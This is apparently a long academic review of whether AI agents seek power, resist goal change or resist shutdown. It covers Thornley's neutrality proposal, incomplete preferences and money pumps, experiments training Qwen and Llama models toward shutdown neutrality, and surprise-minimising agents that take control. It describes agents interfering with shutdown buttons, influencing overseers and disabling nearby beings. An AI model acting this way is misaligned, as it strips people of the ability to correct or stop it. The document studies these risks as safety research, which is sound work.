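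A common reply to doubts about weak motives is that gaining power will have fewer drawbacks for a more capable system. Gallow objects that this assumes something about the agent's desires, which is true for some drawbacks. If the assistant dislikes controlling other people's money, becoming more intelligent won't necessarily make it mind less. But a more capable assistant could gain control of the budget in fewer steps and with less risk of failure. That makes the attempt more attractive to most agents with a use for the budget, unless they object to having the power or to some unavoidable part of gaining it. Capability can also make power less useful, because a better assistant may be able to answer all the letters with the budget it already has.

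If gaining power has no downside, even the slightest preference is enough to justify it. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make someone less likely to press it, or make them more likely to. One of Thornley's six assumptions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result. Thornley proves that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will reliably act to prevent the button being pressed. Suppose staying on is worth 1.001 to the agent, shutting down is worth 1, and interfering lowers the chance of shutdown from 50 to 10 per cent. Interfering then gains the agent 0.0004, which is enough if interfering has no downside, but not if the act itself loses the agent 0.001.

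A preference for complying with requests could give an agent a reason not to gain power. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something foul than leave it, but he drops it when asked.

### Preserving a motive that will change

An agent whose motives will change could try to stop the change, but that may also take a lot of effort or resources. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires it to try. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to apply whatever an agent's goals are.

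In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down cake on Tuesday. She doesn't fail to pursue a goal she has on either day, because there is no cake to refuse on Monday night and she no longer has the goal on Tuesday.

A critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. This will take two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button to preserve it. The critic argued that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps the goal. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answered that means-rationality doesn't forbid agents to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when the failure occurs. The critic responded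 that someone is irrational for refusing to take a necessary means, not for the eventual failure.

The critic's view is more convincing for a goal like Marian's. On the first day she wants the wall to be blue, and losing interest in it later wouldn't satisfy that desire. The timing argument fits desires that matter to an agent only while it has them. A hungry person, for example, doesn't mind that dinner will end her desire for food.

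Another reader described two ways in which an agent might add up the value of its future. Let V₀ be its present values, V₁ and V₂ its values at later times, and s₁ and s₂ the states of the world at those times. The agent could maximise either of these sums:

- V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …, which judges every state by its present values
- V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …, which judges each state by the values it has at the time

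An agent that maximises the sum based on its present values will usually protect them, because otherwise its later choices will serve other values. An agent that maximises the sum based on its changing values would rather give itself goals that are very easy to achieve. In reply to a similar challenge, Southan said that his argument assumes neither approach. He holds that abandoning a goal need not satisfy the agent, but doesn't frustrate it either.

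Several readers thought Southan's argument applied only to extremely short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions each make ten paperclips, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that counts only the paperclips in the next state has no reason to prefer either action, but one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make has a reason to keep its goal. Southan denied that his argument depends on short-sightedness and said it isn't a prediction about what agents will do. He accepted that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational. He claims only that abandoning the goal is not irrational. That leaves Bostrom's prediction largely intact for agents that judge the future by their present values. Southan found it plausible that AI systems will judge the future this way, but noted the reasons for expecting this come from what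 people and current systems are like, not from instrumental rationality alone.

Even an agent that judges the future by its present goal may be unable to act on that goal without changing it. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing that button gives the agent the goal of pressing the right-hand one instead, and pressing the right-hand button restores the original goal.

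The office assistant's active motives change whenever it closes a letter and opens an invoice. Its concern for letters will return with the next one, so it gains little by keeping that concern active. Retraining could remove the concern permanently. If the assistant cares only about the letter in front of it, it has no reason to prevent retraining that will happen after it has finished. If it cares about all the firm's future letters, and retraining would make it careless with them, it has a reason to resist, though the costs and risks may outweigh that reason. But if the retrained assistant would answer letters just as well for some other reason, caring about letters gives the present assistant no reason to preserve that motive.

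## Whether agents with incomplete preferences keep their options open

An agent with incomplete preferences sometimes can't compare the gains from power with the drawbacks. For example, an office assistant that can't rank finishing the annual report early against sparing the staff a week of questions may also be unable to decide how much to give up on Monday to keep both options open until Friday. If agents like this don't keep their options open, a large part of the case for expecting them to seek survival and resources fails.

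We can represent such preferences by a set of utility functions, one for each completion. The agent prefers one option to another only when every function gives it a higher score. Suppose the assistant has two functions:

| Option | Report-first function | Staff-first function |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the report early | 10 | 4 |
| Finish it an hour earlier still | 11 | 5 |
| Spare the staff | 4 | 10 |
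| Compromise | 8 | 8 |

Both functions rank the report that comes an hour earlier above the early one, so the assistant prefers it. Their rankings differ for every other pair, so the assistant has no other preferences among these options.

### Uncertainty about future tastes

Economists have studied the wish to keep options open in people who don't yet know what they will want. Koopmans (1962), in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, a paper he published in 1964, treated a present decision as choosing a set of opportunities from which the person will choose again later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who rank menus and regard each menu as at least as good as any part of it. They may also prefer two menus combined to either one alone, which would make no sense if they already knew which item they would pick. Kreps showed that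 we can represent such people as "uncertain about future tastes". As the economist Sadowski writes the formula, the value of a menu A is

V(A) = sum over s of π(s) × (highest uₛ(x) for any x in A)

Here each s is a taste the person might turn out to have, uₛ is the utility function for that taste, and π(s) is its weight.

Suppose that by Friday a person will have either the report-first or the staff-first tastes, with equal probability. Committing on Monday to the early report is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Keeping both the report and the staff available is worth 10, because she will then pick whichever she wants. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 3 in value to keep both options.

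Some people prefer smaller menus, like a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's analysis to people who sometimes want to commit themselves in advance.

Arlegi and Nieto (2001), in *Incomplete preferences and the preference for flexibility*, start from preferences that may be incomplete, and link the wish for more opportunities to "some uncertainty or vagueness" in them. To predict what an agent will do, we have to distinguish uncertainty from vagueness. A person with uncertain tastes will have a definite taste on Friday, so waiting lets her act on it, and she can give each possible taste a probability. If the assistant's preferences are incomplete or indeterminate, it may still have no definite preference on Friday. Its two functions aren't guesses about a hidden taste, so they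 have no probabilities that we could use for π in Kreps's formula.

### Free options and costly ones

Part of the argument for flexibility still applies. Suppose the assistant can commit to the early report on Monday or leave both jobs open until Friday, when it will choose by one of its two functions. If waiting has no drawbacks of its own, it can't lead to a worse result by that function, because the assistant can still pick the report. By the report-first function, waiting and committing are both worth 10. By the staff-first function, waiting is worth 10 and committing is worth 4. But this holds only for the function the assistant uses on Friday. If it had planned to spare the staff but then chose by the report-first function, the result would fall from 10 to 4 by the staff-first function.

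The result changes if keeping both options lowers the value of the outcome by 1. The larger menu is then worth 9 by either function, while the smaller menu is worth 10 by the report-first function and 4 by the staff-first one. The functions disagree about which menu is better, so the assistant's preferences don't require it to accept that loss to keep both options. The person with uncertain tastes would accept it, because 9 is more than the smaller menu's expected value of 7.

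The assistant might instead pick any option on Friday that it doesn't rank below another, and then even a free option can do harm. If it tosses a coin between the report and the staff, the larger menu is worth an average of 7 by either function. Committing to the report is worth 10 by the report-first function, so keeping the free option is worse by that function.

With three unranked options, the larger menu can be worse on both functions. The compromise is worth 8 on each. If the early report, sparing the staff and the compromise all stay open and the assistant picks one at random, the average is (10 + 4 + 8)/3, or about 7.3, on each function. The assistant would therefore accept a small loss to be left with only the compromise.

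A resolute agent, which makes a plan and sticks to it, avoids this problem. On Monday it can plan to leave everything open and take the compromise on Friday, so it gets exactly what it would have got from the smaller menu. For such an agent, a larger menu is never worse if keeping it requires no sacrifice, as in Tarsney's relation of inclusion. It can be better if the agent may learn something useful before it has to choose.

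Suppose a client has a 20 per cent chance of cancelling by Friday, which would make the report worthless by both functions. Committing to the report is worth 8 by the report-first function and 3.2 by the staff-first one. Finishing the report unless the client cancels, and otherwise sparing the staff, is worth 8.8 and 5.2. Flexibility therefore adds 0.8 by the first function and 2 by the second. If staying flexible also takes away some fixed amount of value by both functions, the assistant prefers the flexible plan when that amount is below 0.8 and prefers committing when it is above 2. Between 0.8 and 2, its preferences don't rank the two options.

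The same reasoning applies to power. Suppose that control of the firm's budget would let the assistant hire help and do both jobs, for a score of 15 by each function. If gaining control takes 3 points off that score, control is worth 12 by both functions. That is better than every option in the table, so the assistant prefers it. If gaining control takes off 6 points, control is worth 9, and the assistant may finish the report instead. The person with uncertain tastes would still take control, because no option in the table is worth more than 8 to her on average. Incomplete preferences therefore allow an agent to decline power only when some completion ranks another option above taking it.

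Indeterminate preferences lead to a similar result. An assistant with such preferences definitely prefers the budget at a price of 3, because that is true on every reading of what it wants. At a price of 6, no fact settles whether it prefers the budget. Philosophers disagree about whether people's preferences are incomplete or indeterminate. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), by Johan Gustafsson, discusses someone who can't rank a career as a clarinettist against a career in law. Her preferences are incomplete on one standard interpretation and indeterminate on the other.

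An agent could also have a separate rule for choices that its preferences don't settle. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* analyses the rule "don't commit; just leave options open". Under standard assumptions, even the slightest indecision then makes an agent prefer flexibility in all its choices, so it never prefers fewer options as a way to avoid temptation. Such an agent would reliably keep its options open, but because of the rule rather than the gaps in its preferences.

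Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde's *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* instead models people for whom a single pair of options they can't rank can make a menu less attractive. In a later experiment, reported in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences* (2022), they found that people's attitudes to having more choice varied with their preferences over the alternatives.

### The money pump

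An agent with incomplete preferences may make trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. Suppose the assistant is about to finish the report an hour earlier than planned. Someone offers to let it spare the staff instead, and it accepts, since it ranks neither option above the other. Then someone offers it a report that is still early, but later than the one it gave up, and it accepts again for the same reason. It now has an option it ranks below the one it started with. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses sequences of trades to argue that rationality requires complete preferences.

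The assistant's preferences allow these trades but don't force them. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule that prevents the loss. The agent looks ahead at the available plans and may follow any acceptable one, unless an earlier plan would have given it something it prefers. Once the assistant has given up the report that came an hour earlier, it may keep sparing the staff but may not switch to the merely early report. Petersen proves that an agent following his rule never carries out a plan when it could have chosen one it prefers, and he extends the result to cases in which the agent is uncertain what will happen.

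Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments rest on a substantive assumption that is probably false. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) notes that some philosophers argue against resolute choice from the premise that an agent's preference between two options shouldn't depend on what happened earlier. The assistant breaks this rule when it refuses the early report only because it once had something better. Gustafsson's book includes a chapter against resolute choice. Thornley replies that designers needn't decide whether such behaviour is irrational. A machine that can stick to a plan won't lose anything in the money pump, so it has no reason from the money pump to complete its preferences. For predicting behaviour, Thornley's reply is enough if training produces agents that stick to their plans.

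### Trades among subagents

Petersen's rule raises another worry, which he calls trammelling. As an agent makes more choices, it might come to act as though its preferences were complete. For example, the assistant that gave up the better report must now refuse the one that is only early, just as it would if it preferred sparing the staff.

Petersen argues that this narrowing doesn't happen when the agent knows all its options from the start. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go either way. Some narrowing can occur if unexpected options turn up later, but Petersen proves that it has a limit. Suppose the options fall into groups, with every pair inside a group ranked and no pair across groups ranked. The agent can then always still choose freely among at least as many options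 as there are groups.

The AI researcher John Wentworth objected that safety depends on what the mule does after it sets out. Suppose an agent has no preference about whether people press its shutdown button and picks a plan in which nobody does. It might then carry out the plan by stopping anyone who tries. Petersen replied that his rule isn't meant to prevent this on its own, and that Thornley's design adds further conditions on how the agent chooses. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth agrees that an agent with the behaviour people want would have to show gaps in its preferences. The dispute is about whether a capable agent would keep them.

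In 2019, Wentworth described an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, that changes nothing unless all of them agree. Such a committee can't lose by trading in circles. By 2023, however, he and David Lorell were arguing that agents with incomplete preferences follow plans that are worse, by their own standards, than others available to them, because the subagents could do better by trading with each other.

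Suppose the assistant has one subagent for letters and another for thrift. Tomorrow it will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One offer would raise the letters subagent's utility by 3 and lower the thrift subagent's by 1, and the other would do the reverse. If each subagent can veto the offer that harms it, the assistant will refuse whichever offer arrives and gain nothing. If the subagents agree today to accept either offer, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Both subagents favour this agreement, so the assistant prefers it, and from then on it treats letters and thrift as equally important in these two cases.

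A reader of Petersen's proof pointed out that even an agent without real subagents could notice that its preferences divide up in this way and trade the parts against each other to acquire more resources overall. Petersen answered that his agent can't predictably improve on its plan. The reader replied that this might be true only because the agent was already making such trades.

Both can be right. An agent that plans well will accept every bargain that all its completions favour, and will look more like an agent with a single goal wherever such bargains are available. But a bargain can't settle a choice if every option makes something worse by some completion. The assistant in the earlier example, which could buy the budget for 6, has no such bargain available if this is the only choice it will ever face. Gaps in an agent's preferences are therefore more likely to matter in rare, one-off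 decisions than in repeated dealings over money and resources.

### Lives of different lengths

Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems accept shutdown. He calls an agent's possible life, from start to shutdown, a trajectory. His ideal agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length, perhaps for more paperclips or for more money in its user's account, but none between trajectories of different lengths. In his behavioural terms, an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

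An agent that was merely indifferent between a shorter and a longer life would have a reason to resist shutdown if the longer life improved even slightly. Someone who can't rank pistachio ice cream against mint might still choose the pistachio if the shop made the mint worse by adding raisins, but Thornley wants the agent to lack a preference between the two lives however much either is improved or worsened.

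An agent that chose at random between lives of different lengths might seem likely to resist shutdown about half the time. Thornley replies that a competent agent never treats any length as impossible, so its real choices are between gambles over the same possible lengths. In his example, an agent that wants only paperclips can allow shutdown or use some resources to make it less likely:

| | Total if it lasts one step | Total if it lasts two steps | Chance of lasting two steps | Expected total |
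|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent allows it, because resisting would mean making one paperclip fewer, however long its life turns out to be. He calls this property neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to make a life of one length more likely than a life of another.

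Incomplete preferences alone do not make an agent neutral. A utility function that adds 100 to every longer life and one that adds 100 to every shorter life both agree with all the agent's preferences between lives of the same length, but the first ranks resisting shutdown higher and the second ranks allowing it higher. If the agent had preferences only where all its completions agree, it would have no preference between resisting and allowing shutdown, and could do either.

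Thornley closes this gap by adding the condition that an agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes prefers not to give something up to make some of them more likely. If an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to pick your flavour, and you would have chosen at random, you won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley also expects training to teach agents this preference, because a user who doesn't mind which of two identical cups of coffee a robot brings won't want it to bribe the barista for the one on the right.

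These examples are convincing when the outcomes are similar, but less so for a choice like the one between the clarinet and the law. Someone might toss a coin between those careers and still see a reason, on one way of valuing them, to give something up for better odds of the clarinet. Capable agents may not meet Thornley's condition automatically, so designers may have to train them to meet it.

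### What a neutral agent would still do

A neutral agent can still invest. Under some further conditions, Thornley derives a rule by which the agent adds up its results for each length of time it might last, without weighting them by probability. Suppose it can earn its user $1 at the first step or $3 at the second. Taking the dollar earns 1 whether the agent lasts one step or two, for a total of 2. Waiting earns nothing if it lasts one step and 3 if it lasts two, for a total of 3, so the agent waits.

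By the same rule, an agent that wants paperclips may gather money and machines if they help enough in the cases where it runs longer before being shut down. Thornley's proposal therefore targets only self-preservation among the convergent means, and leaves the incentive to acquire resources largely intact.

The rule also gives the same answer whether an early shutdown has a probability of 1 per cent or 99 per cent. A critic of an earlier version, *The Shutdown Problem*, objected that if designers could make agents care about very unlikely cases, they could make AI safe more simply. They could, for example, train a system to do what people would have wanted in an unlikely world where everyone had agreed not to build AI before solving the safety problem.

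Thornley discusses several cases in which a neutral agent might still avoid shutdown. It might build a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button simply because that was the most convenient place, so he recommends several ways to shut it down. It might also build other agents that aren't neutral, but he points out that exact copies would share its neutrality and are much easier to make than altered ones.

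The case is harder when surviving would be evidence of the agent's own power. Suppose that if the agent resists and lasts two steps, it can conclude that it is able to make 10 paperclips at the second step. Adding the paperclips it would make if it lasted one step to those it would make if it lasted two gives 0 + 10 = 10 for resisting and 1 + 3 = 4 for allowing shutdown, so the agent resists. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, a feeble attempt yields 11 paperclips if the agent lasts two steps, so the agent prefers a feeble attempt, which raises its chance of lasting that long only from 10 to 10.01 per cent.

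Thorstad compares a neutral agent to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to prison. The man forgets that paying makes prison less likely. Thornley had considered a similar case, in which a car owner pays a shady character not to smash his windscreen. He replied that the payment makes sense only because the owner prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to keeping the money and having a smashed one. The neutral agent has no matching preference for a longer life, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

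This reply answers the charge that the agent reasons badly, but not Thorstad's complaint that the agent will be less useful. If a power cut counts as shutdown, a neutral assistant wouldn't spend a dollar of its user's money on a backup battery, even if the battery would save a month of work. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax", and they can be arbitrarily large. He thinks developers should find out how likely dangerous resistance to shutdown is before they accept these losses.

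### Training agents to be neutral

Researchers have begun to train agents this way. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Thornley, Roman and colleagues used gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves between squares to collect coins. The agent can also press a button that delays the end of the game. It plays the same grid many times, and its reward for a coin shrinks each time it repeats a game length. If the reward shrinks by a tenth each time, an agent that has chosen the long game three times and the short game once will earn 0.9², or 81 per cent, as much for playing the long game next as for playing the short game equally well. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths, and the best it can do is choose at random. These simple agents learned to vary the length of the game while collecting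 coins effectively.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. The researchers measured neutrality on a scale that reaches 1 when an agent chooses two lengths equally often. In new gridworlds, networks trained by two standard methods scored 0.75 and 0.77, about what an agent would score if it chose the same length just under four times in five. The networks also collected 11 and 18 per cent more of the coins available for their chosen length than ordinarily trained networks did. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that random choice kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

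Those percentages don't measure the loss that Thorstad describes, because they compare an agent only with the best it could have done in a game of the same length. In his example, a game lasts two steps, but pressing the button adds three more. An ordinary agent tends to press the button and collect both coins, while a neutral agent does so only half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to what people mean by usefulness, but rewarding it would teach agents to prefer longer games.

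They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 questions. Each question offered a good and a bad option for a short life and for a long one. Before training, Qwen chose a long life 99.5 per cent of the time and Llama 78.9 per cent. After training, on new kinds of task, Qwen chose a long life 48.7 per cent of the time and Llama 50.2 per cent, and both models almost always chose the good option for whichever length they picked.

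A more important test was whether the models would accept a loss to avoid shutdown, a choice they hadn't faced in training. In each of 500 questions, one option made a longer life more likely and raised the expected score, but lowered the score for each possible length of life, as in Thornley's paperclip example.

| | Average probability of delaying shutdown | Questions where delaying was the likeliest choice |
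|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen after training | 29.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama before training | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama after training | 22.7% | 0% |

How much this improvement matters depends on how a system turns probabilities into actions. If it always takes the likeliest option, the trained models almost never give something up to delay shutdown. If it samples from the probabilities, a model with a 30 per cent chance of doing so at each opportunity has a 97 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten opportunities, assuming the choices are independent, whereas neutrality requires that it never do so.

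Control questions showed that the two models had learned different things. When delaying shutdown improved the score for every length, Qwen tended to choose delay, as a neutral agent should. Llama tended to avoid delay even then, so it may have learned to avoid any option that affects shutdown, rather than only to avoid giving up score to affect it. In an earlier version of the experiment, where a smaller Llama model could gain time by influencing a human overseer, training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent.

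## Whether agents that minimise surprise seek control

The agents in the preceding sections all want something, even if they can't rank everything they want. Some theories of the brain instead describe an animal as keeping its observations predictable, and explain eating, exploring and fleeing as ways of doing so. An agent like this might gather resources and control its surroundings without having any final goal, or it might find a quiet place and stay there.

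### Surprise and free energy

Surprise has a technical meaning in these theories. For an agent with a model m of the world, the surprise of an observation o is

surprise = −ln p(o | m)

where p(o | m) is the probability that the model gives to the observation. If that probability is 0.99, the surprise is about 0.01. If it is 0.01, the surprise is about 4.6.

An observation can have many hidden causes, so its exact probability is often too hard to calculate. Free energy is a substitute that an agent can calculate and that is never lower than the surprise. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the formula, which in words is

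free energy = surprise + error in the agent's beliefs about hidden causes

The error is zero when the agent has updated its beliefs exactly as the evidence requires. Suppose an animal that puts the chance of a nearby predator at 10 per cent hears a rustle. A rustle has a probability of 0.8 if there is a predator and 0.2 if there is only wind. The overall probability of a rustle is therefore 0.26, so the surprise is 1.35. If the animal keeps its estimate at 10 per cent, its free energy is 1.47. Raising the estimate to 31 per cent lowers the free energy to 1.35. No further change in its beliefs can lower it, so the animal has to act if it is to hear fewer surprising noises.

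To choose a plan, an agent must consider observations it hasn't made yet. In active inference, it does this by choosing plans with low expected free energy. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, divide expected free energy into risk and ambiguity. Risk measures how far the states that a plan would probably produce differ from those the agent is built to expect. Ambiguity measures how little the agent's observations would reveal about hidden facts.

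Suppose an animal is built to expect to spend half its evenings in the burrow and half outside. A plan that certainly keeps it in the burrow has a risk of ln 2, or 0.69, while a plan that decides by coin toss has a risk of zero. The animal therefore prefers the toss, whereas an expected-utility maximiser that valued both places equally wouldn't care. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues described this as a tendency to "keep their options open" and found that it helped explain people's choices in a simple experiment (*Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, 2015). But a coin toss gives the animal no control over where it ends up, so preferring varied outcomes isn't the same as seeking power.

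### The dark room

If animals minimise surprise, why don't they find an empty, dark room and stay there? Nothing happens there, so nothing should surprise them. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

Karl Friston, who developed the free-energy theory, answers that surprise depends on the model as well as on the observations. By "model" he means the whole organism, including its body and the expectations that evolution gave it. A dark room provides uniform sensations, but an animal whose model predicts food, light and company will find them surprising and leave. Some animals live in caves, and their models predict darkness.

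The information theorist Christopher Thornton objects that this allows almost any behaviour. He imagines camera robots at a football ground that all minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot compares it only with the statistics of the image, finds it unremarkable and does nothing. Another understands football, recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston replies that evolution or a designer would select the robot with the lowest average free energy in its environment. Even so, we can't predict what a particular robot will do until we know its model, just as we can't predict what an ordinary agent will do until we know something about its desires.

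*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) renewed the objection. Sun and Firestone point out that hunger wouldn't drive a pure surprise minimiser out of the dark room, because hunger is predictable. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying there with his eyes shut and forecasting his own future: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." They also argue that Friston's answer faces a dilemma. Either it is false that people have predictions about how long they stay in dark rooms, or the theory can explain anything by adding a suitable prediction, for example that we dance because we predict that we won't stand still. They compare this kind of explanation with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing.

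*Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, replies that an agent which minimises surprise over a long period has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it will leave the room to explore even if this surprises it at first. *Controlled Optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, replies by emphasising optimistic predictions: an animal goes on predicting healthy blood sugar during a famine, and makes the prediction true by finding food. How strongly a prediction drives action depends on its precision, which is roughly the agent's confidence in it. In a hunger striker, a political expectation temporarily has more precision than the body's expectation of food. Expectations whose influence varies like this behave much like context-bound drives.

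Sun and Firestone answered both replies in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. They imagine adding a drip and a thermostat to the dark room so that it meets every bodily need, and doubt that anyone would stay even then. They also object that Seth and colleagues don't specify how long the long term is. In their best example, someone going out for the evening makes the pessimistic prediction that she will drink too much, so she brings less cash and asks her friends to watch her. If predictions drove action, her prediction should lead her to drink too much.

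An agent that confidently predicted its own death would not be surprised by it, so if minimising surprise is its only motive, it has no reason to preserve itself. The problem is worse if surprise is added up over time. When observations come from a fixed list, each one's surprise is zero or more, so an agent could keep its total low by ceasing to observe anything. Friston avoids this by using the average over time and by treating states that lead to death as ones a living thing doesn't expect. Similarly, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote write into their simulated agent's preferences that running out of energy is improbable.

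### Whether expectations are desires

In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein (2018) argues that models that rely purely on prediction can't account for motivation, and that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or require too much computation. He allows that the free-energy principle might escape the problem, but only as an idealised model that is literally false of real organisms. In a later note, *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) describes the theory as having "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) count him among the critics who think explaining action requires desires at some point.

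If they are right, an expectation is really a desire when an animal acts to fulfil it and keeps it despite contrary evidence. Sun and Firestone make this charge directly. They argue that we can't tell which predictions are optimistic until we know what the agent wants. For an ascetic, the optimistic prediction is a day of solitary meditation, while for someone else it is a feast.

Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that the theory has no essential distinction between desires and predictions, but they regard this as an advantage because it lets them explain how a goal turns into a mere belief. For example, a child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics may discover that she isn't and revise her expectations. This may help psychologists understand where motives come from, but the objection is hard to answer if the aim is to predict whether an agent will seek power. *Cooperation and Social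 Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* describes minimising surprise as an extension of maximising utility, with a bonus for varied outcomes. The logarithm of the probability that the agent is built to assign to an outcome serves as that outcome's utility. Gallow's question about how many utility functions favour power then becomes a question about how many sets of built-in expectations do.

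### Holding an unstable world still

An agent with no built-in expectations is a cleaner test, because it can't have a desire disguised as an expectation. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents that start every episode with an empty model. During the episode, the agent fits a probability distribution to the states it has already visited. Its reward for each new state is the logarithm of that state's probability, so familiar states earn more reward.

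An agent that minimises surprise has little to do in a game where nothing happens until the player moves. Berseth and colleagues therefore chose unstable environments, where events disturb the agent even if it does nothing. In *Tetris*, pieces keep falling however the agent plays, and a badly managed board passes through one unfamiliar arrangement after another. After training, the agent cleared rows almost perfectly and never lost, although it was not rewarded for either. It did as well as an agent trained to avoid losing. Agents that sought novelty piled up increasingly varied patterns of blocks and played worse over time.

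Similar agents learned to dodge fireballs in the video game *Doom*. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground, and another stayed on a pedestal while objects hit it. In a haunted house, the agent put up with more surprise early on to reach a safe room that its pursuers couldn't enter and whose doors moved between episodes. It found the room only when it was also rewarded for exploring.

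The researchers measured how unstable an environment is by comparing the variety of states that different agents visited. In *Tetris*, the novelty seeker's variety score was only 1.5 above an untrained agent's, while the surprise minimiser's was 11.9 below it. In *Berzerk*, an Atari game, the novelty seeker scored 17.2 above the untrained agent and the surprise minimiser 2.9 below. The researchers expected their method to do badly on most Atari games, which are more like *Berzerk*. Their results therefore show that surprise minimisers take control where control is the only way to avoid surprise.

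Berseth and colleagues also filled the agent's model in advance with a *Tetris* board arranged as a box or a checkerboard. The agent then stacked the falling pieces into a rough copy of that arrangement. Giving the agent an expectation had the same effect as giving it a goal, which supports Klein's side of the argument.

### Finding things out in order to control them

These agents may still hide if the environment has a hiding place. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, built a small world with an empty room on the left and a busy room on the right. Coloured particles move about in the busy room until the agent tags them, which stops them permanently. The agent sees only a small area around itself, which in the larger version is a five-by-five block of a fifteen-by-fifteen grid with five particles. An agent trained to make its observations unsurprising often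 hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.

Rhinehart and colleagues wanted an agent whose objective covered things it couldn't see. Their agent learns a model of the world that includes objects out of view, and its beliefs about a particle become less certain while it looks elsewhere. Its objective is to keep those beliefs both certain and unchanging over the whole episode. Looking away from a particle leaves the agent uncertain, while watching it move gives the agent certain beliefs that keep changing. The agent can avoid both problems by stopping the particle.

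Accordingly, the agents trained for stable beliefs found and stopped the particles, while one trained only to gain information found them and watched. In a *Doom* arena, the main version of the stable-belief agent kept turning and shot monsters reliably. The information gatherer turned until a monster was close and then kept it in view. In a third world, where a box bounced around a large room, the main version usually froze the box. A version with an extra reward for information tended to trap the box against a wall without freezing it, perhaps because the agent could still learn from the box's remaining movement.

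The method depends on exploration, because an agent has no reason to control something it doesn't know about. The researchers therefore trained a separate policy to explore and used its experience to improve the model. Without exploration, an agent could stay in the empty room because it had never discovered the particles.

Rhinehart and colleagues also warn that, outside a simulation, several robots with this aim in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other, since each is a source of uncertainty to the rest. An agent without safeguards might also learn to trap or destroy living things around it, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would leave it less uncertain. This is close to Omohundro's prediction about taking control at others' expense, but the agent needn't want anything that other creatures have, because their movement is enough to make it uncertain.

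### Seeking options directly

Other researchers give agents a motive to have options, such as empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) defines empowerment as the mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow, which measures how much knowing the actions helps predict the results. The calculation uses the mix of actions that maximises this quantity. If four actions lead reliably to four different places, empowerment is ln 4. If all four lead to the same place, or to places chosen at random, it is zero. Unlike the POWER of Turner and colleagues, empowerment does not involve rewards.

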